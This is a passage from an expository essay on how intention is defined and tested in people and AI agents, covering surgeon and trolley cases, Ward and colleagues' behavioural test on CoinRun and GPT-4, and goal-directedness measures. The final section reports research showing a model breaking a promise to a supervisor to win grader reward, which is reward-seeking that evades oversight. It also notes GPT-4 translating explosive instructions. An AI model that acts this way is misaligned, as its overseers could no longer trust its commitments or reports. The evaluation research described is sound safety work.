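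If the patient dies, whether the surgeon killed him intentionally is a harder test for the causal account than it looks. Suppose he was in the harmed group and would have lived without the operation. The surgeon operated because she wanted him not to die, and he died because she operated. Her attitude towards his death therefore caused it, through an ordinary decision. On the simplest reading, Quillien and German's definition would imply that she killed him intentionally.

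It would be odd to say that a patient died because the doctor wanted him to live, even if this is literally true of a patient whom the operation harms. A graded notion of cause avoids this result. Across the alternatives, the doctor's wanting the patient to live makes his death less likely, so the correlation between her desire and his death is −0.25.

### Results that the agent did not want

Most of these experiments concern results that the agent wanted. The best-known experiment on a side effect is Knobe's story of a company chairman, which Quillien and German repeated with 198 participants. In the story, a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he does not care about the environment and approves the programme, which then harms the environment. Participants rated whether he harmed it intentionally on a scale from 1 to 9, and the average was 7.26.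 When the programme helped the environment instead, the average rating for whether he helped it intentionally was only 3.06.

Quillien and German explain the difference by what people expect of the chairman. If he had cared about the environment as he should, he would have rejected the harmful programme, so the harm happened because he did not care. He would have approved the helpful programme either way. Participants rated his not caring as more of a cause of the harm (7.23) than of the help (4.42). The experiment also fits Duff's claim that people bring about a foreseen side effect intentionally only if it gave them a reason against acting, since the harm was such a reason and the help was not.

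The same reasoning separates the surgeon in the running example from the one who takes a 90% risk of killing her patient to relieve his pain. The first surgeon already values her patient's life as much as people expect, and would still operate if she valued it more. The second would not operate if she valued her patient's life properly. The causal account therefore predicts that people would be more willing to say that the second surgeon killed her patient intentionally, even though she did not want him dead. But the harm in the chairman's case was certain, and he was indifferent to it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a surgeon who takes a risk. Nadelhoffer's drunk driver caused deaths that he did not want and that were far from certain, and nearly everyone denied that he caused them intentionally, though the story does not specify whether he thought about the risk.

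The most relevant evidence about intending a particular value is the trolley experiment that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran to test their 2015 definition, because it asked about the agent's purpose. They showed 100 people eleven versions of the side-track case in which Hank diverts the trolley, with one, two or five strangers, or his brother, on each track. They asked whether Hank threw the switch "in order to kill" the people on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill those on the main track.

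In every version, people were more likely to think that Hank acted to save than to kill, although the switch did both. They were most likely to think that he meant to kill when the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when it killed his brother. A model that combined the 2015 definition with guesses about whom Hank wanted to save or kill closely matched participants' average answers, with a correlation of 0.97 using five adjustable parameters and 0.95 using three.

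This is good evidence that people distinguish an intended death from a side effect in roughly the way the causal definitions do. But it cannot show which of those definitions is best for the surgeon's case, because the result of Hank's switch is certain, and the rules for picking out the intended value disagree only when the result is uncertain.

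## Finding the intended value from an agent's behaviour

The definitions of intention take the agent's probabilities and utilities as given. People judging Hank's trolley case had to guess at his, and people judging a machine face a similar problem because they can't look up a trained system's utilities. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that needs only the agent's behaviour. An observer holds an outcome fixed and checks whether the agent still acts the same way.

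### Watching for a change of policy

Their Definition 13 represents the agent by a function Γ, which they call a policy oracle. For each intervention on the causal model, Γ gives the policy that the agent would then follow. Let M be the model without interventions and π the policy the agent follows in it. The agent *behaviourally intends* the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting e if one can choose a set Y and lists of settings, under the same rules as in Definition 6, such that

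1. Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with each variable in Y held, in its listed settings, at the value it would have under π);
2. nothing can be dropped from Y or from any of the lists without condition 1 failing.

A visible change of policy thus replaces the comparison of expected utilities. Theorem 14 states that the two definitions agree if

1. the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every intervention;
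2. it follows π instead of an alternative only if π is strictly better.

To prove this, first suppose the agent switches to another policy when an outcome is held at the value π would have given it. Holding the outcome there doesn't change how well π does, since π would have produced it anyway. If the agent is still maximising expected utility, the other policy must now do at least as well as π, which is what Definition 6 requires. Conversely, if the other policy now does better than π, an optimal agent switches to it. If it only does equally well, the agent switches by the second condition.

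The second condition matters for a surgeon who doesn't mind the effort of operating. Suppose her operation saves some patients and harms nobody. If those patients were safe without it, operating and not operating would be equally good for her. If she then operated out of habit, an observer would wrongly conclude that she had never been trying to save anyone.

The theorem also assumes that the reference set contains every option the agent might switch to. Daniel, the philanthropist, could switch to programme 2, so an observer would find that he intended to support the schools and not the clinics, even if the modeller had compared programme 1 only with doing nothing. Inferring Daniel's intention from his behaviour means that the modeller doesn't choose which alternatives to compare, but it doesn't give the answer that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wanted.

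If the agent is not robustly optimal, a change in its policy is weaker evidence of what it intends. Ward and colleagues accept that Definition 13 can attribute intentions to any system that adapts to interventions, but they think the attribution is more appropriate the better the system can be described as a utility-maximiser.

### A crude test and a careful one

An observer can easily run the wrong version of this test. For example, the observer might tell the surgeon that her patient will die whatever anyone does. If she believes this and doesn't operate, the observer would wrongly conclude that she had been trying to kill him.

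Guaranteeing death in all four groups is a mistake, because Definition 13 allows the observer to hold death fixed only where operating would have led to it, among doomed and harmed patients. The surgeon should hear that any patient who would die if she operated will also die if she doesn't. This changes the outcome only for harmed patients, who would otherwise survive without the operation. It lowers the value of not operating from 30 to 20, so she has more reason to operate.

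| What the surgeon believes | Operating | Not operating | Does she operate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 69 | 30 | Yes |
| He will die whatever anyone does | −1 | 0 | No |
| He will live whatever anyone does | 99 | 100 | No |
| If he would die with the operation, he will die without it | 69 | 20 | Yes |
| If he would live with the operation, he will live without it | 69 | 80 | No |

The second and third rows show the crude test, which marks both death and life as intended. The last two rows show the careful test, which marks only life as intended. The observer doesn't need to know which group the patient is in, but must get the surgeon to believe a rather strange conditional promise.

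The crude test identifies which variable the agent intends to affect but not which value she intends, like the simple test that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner started from. When the variable has only two values, one more fact is enough to find the intended one. For example, the surgeon thinks that operating raises her patient's chance of living from 30% to 70%, and she would not operate for that effect if she wanted him dead. With three outcomes, this shortcut may not be enough, but the careful test still works. For the operation that can lead to reduced lung function or full health, it gives the same answer as Definition 6, that the surgeon intends both kinds of survival.

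The two tests differ only when an act can turn out in more than one way. If operating were certain to save the patient, guaranteeing his survival in every setting would be the same as guaranteeing it wherever operating would have led to it. Neither test would be applied to his death, because operating could not lead to it.

### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first apply Definition 13 to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on such levels learned to run to the end, and it still ran there when researchers put the coin in front of it. Guaranteeing it the coin did not change its policy, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin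 was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

This was the crude test, since the coin was available whatever the setting. It probably introduces little error here, because a competent player nearly always reaches its target. Ward and colleagues also did not check larger sets of outcomes, a step they call infeasible in practice. They add that, strictly, the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. The experiment did distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level, two goals that had looked the same during training.

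In their other demonstrations, they used GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They described a situation in the prompt, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and treated a change in the reply's meaning as evidence that GPT-4 had intended that outcome.

In one case, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it advised him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help.

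In another example, GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana". Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed when the user suggested a banana himself, but when he suggested an apple, it kept hinting at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. So it had intended him to say "banana" and not "apple".

These tests are also crude, and they omit the check that would have exposed the trap. If the prompt had said that the user would never say "banana", whatever GPT-4 wrote, and GPT-4 had then stopped hinting, the crude test would imply that it had been trying to stop him from saying the word. The "apple" prompt doesn't raise this problem, because someone who has said "apple" can still say "banana". Likewise, GPT-4 might have changed its advice about the heart attack if the user had said that no ambulance could reach him. The demonstrations are good evidence about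 which variables mattered to GPT-4's replies. It is reasonable to guess that GPT-4 was aiming at the good value of each, but that guess is based on the instructions and on what OpenAI trained the model to do.

Ward and colleagues found one case ambiguous. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, when a user asked it to, but refused when he added that he already knew how to make C-4. A naive reading of Definition 13 implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, since it refused to help when he already knew.

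They offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. It would then be like Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and would not have intended the user to learn to make C-4. Or GPT-4 may have known all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have taught him intentionally.

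On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Unlike a true intervention, a sentence in a prompt can also change what the model believes or which goal it pursues. A third prompt that named the explosive without mentioning what the user knew would have helped test for this. If GPT-4 had refused that prompt too, its earlier refusal would not be evidence about what it wanted the user to know.

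### Keys, doors and other means

Ward and colleagues also tested a goal that required an intermediate step. They told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and, once he had, tried to get him to say "banana".

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test many more times. Their agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in a small grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. Removing the door achieves what the key was for, so by the logic of Definition 13 the agent had mostly intended to get the door open. But the key also attracted the agent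 somewhat even when it was useless. In the grids without a door, 75% of the agent's wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues supplied the final goal themselves, so their experiment identifies a value only for the intermediate step. Even for that step, a door that no key could open might also have stopped the agent from fetching the key. They also decoded a rough map of the grid, including the agent's position and the goal, from the model's internal activity. That could help with cases like the C-4 translation, where the question is what the model believed.

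### Agents that cannot take in the news

Definition 13 assumes that the agent can respond when an outcome becomes secure, which a *model-free* agent may be unable to do. Such an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state, and once training ends it looks the action up without predicting anything. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin argue that it can still have intentions, because Duff's account does not mention planning. If training rewards the agent for an outcome, one can say it wants that outcome. If training made an action more likely because it led to the outcome, one can say the agent acts for that reason. They concede that calling this a belief may be a stretch.

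Suppose an automated surgeon learned to operate in this way. If its patients would now survive without surgery, it would keep operating unless the change appeared in the states it looks up. An observer using Definition 13 would conclude that it had never intended to save them. To run the test properly, the observer would have to retrain it on patients who survive anyway and see whether it still learned to operate. This fits Ashton and Franklin's suggestion that model-free agents may count as intentional only when considered together with their training environment.

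For agents that keep an estimate of future reward, they suggest a test based on disappointment, but they do not develop it fully. Such a test could identify the intended value. With the human surgeon's numbers, the estimate would drop from 69 to −1 if the patient died and rise to 99 if he lived. But the estimate would also rise after good news the agent had no part in, such as a viewer falling asleep with the app running, so the test would share a fault of the best-possible-outcome rule.

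Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that watching an agent in ordinary conditions, even for a long time, cannot always replace interventions. They describe a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works. The observer has the same data and knows that the system's goal is for the treatment to succeed. The system then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure. On one causal model that fits all the data, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. On another model that fits equally well, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer cannot tell which model the system uses, so cannot predict its choice.

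The data sometimes rule out a choice, especially if the fixed value was already common. But an observer generally has to hold a variable fixed, or make the agent believe it is fixed, to learn what the agent would do in that case.

### How close the agent comes to a goal

A thesis by Cano Córdoba, *Towards Responsible AI*, measures intention without holding any outcome fixed. It models the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action leads to other states with known probabilities. An intention is a set of states that the agent works towards. For any such goal, let P_max be the highest probability of reaching it under any allowed policy, P_min the lowest, and P_ag the probability under the agent's own policy. Then

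- agency = P_max − P_min;
- intention quotient = (P_ag − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

Agency measures how much the agent could affect whether it reaches the goal, and the quotient measures how much of that power it used to reach the goal. Cano Córdoba uses a scale because an agent can intend a goal and still fall short of the best policy, for example if its training ended early or it had other goals.

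The surgeon can give her patient a 70% or a 30% chance of living, and she chooses 70%, so her quotient is 1 for his living and 0 for his dying. Her agency is 0.4 for each. The heir who cancels the operation has a quotient of 0 for the patient's living and 1 for his dying. The method therefore identifies the intended value without using utilities, but only if the observer names that value in advance.

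But the quotient does not distinguish an intended result from a side effect. Operating is certain to use up a box of gloves that would certainly be saved by not operating, so the surgeon's quotient and agency for using up gloves are both 1. The surgeon who takes a 90% risk of killing a patient to relieve his pain has a quotient of 1 and an agency of 0.9 for his death. These scores make her look like a murderer, although she would be delighted if he lived. Cano Córdoba speaks only of *evidence* of intention, and notes that a high quotient in a single state may have other explanations.

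The thesis applies the method to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The car's quotient averaged 0.73 and its agency averaged 0.18 over the events leading to the collision. Both were below the thresholds for a finding of intention, which were 0.75 and 0.5, so there was not enough evidence. The method then varies the circumstances, such as how slippery the road is and whether the truck is there, to find similar events in which the car had more control. The surgeon's agency of 0.4 would also be too low for any finding of intention about her patient's life or death.

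Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a fraction of the same form for a different purpose. They place a model's score on a task on a scale that runs from the score of random actions to the score the model could have reached by fully using its abilities. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring their heights with an unreliable instrument. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Because the experimenters set the goal, this method doesn't identify an intended variable or value. But it is relevant to Theorem 14, because a model that doesn't fully use its abilities is not robustly optimal and may fail to change its policy when it should.

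The Functional Intentionality Test, which *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes for regulating AI systems, is even less specific. Evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then average the scores. The average identifies neither a variable nor a value, and the surgeon and the heir could easily get the same one. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet tried the test on real systems.

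*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural measures depend on how the observer defines goals and agents, and that measures based on a model's internal states depend on how the observer interprets those states. The loop version of the trolley case partly supports this view, since the bystander's intentions depend on which variables the modeller chooses. But once the modeller has chosen the variables, whether the surgeon would still operate is a question of fact.

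### Giving a model opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) find a value in a way that avoids the trap. They wanted to know whether language models do what their developers intend or what the *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers, will reward. The two usually coincide, so a model's ordinary behaviour doesn't show which it is doing.

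They trained two copies of a model on different sets of made-up documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards some feature f and the developer prefers its opposite. In the second copy's, these preferences are swapped. The "grader gap" is the rate at which the first copy produces f minus the rate at which the second does. Swapping the preferences reverses which act leads to approval, rather than guaranteeing approval. One could do the same to the surgeon by convincing her that her patient has a 70% chance of living if she leaves him alone and 30% if she operates. She would no longer operate, whereas a surgeon who wanted him dead now would.

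*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, explains why one set of documents would not be enough. A model that read only that graders like f might produce more of it to please the grader, because it inferred that users like f too, or just because it had read so much about f. The researchers used documents because models often distrust claims in a prompt. In one case, a model recognised a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with the developer instead. This distrust is a problem for the method Ward and colleagues used with GPT-4, at least for newer models.

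Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish its work without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. To check the method, they also trained three models to please the user, the grader or the developer. On short programming tasks, the gap always favoured the party the model had learned to please.

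This comparison identifies a value, since the gap would be negative for a model that was trying to displease its grader. But it only covers values that the experimenters have thought of. It also doesn't show whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.
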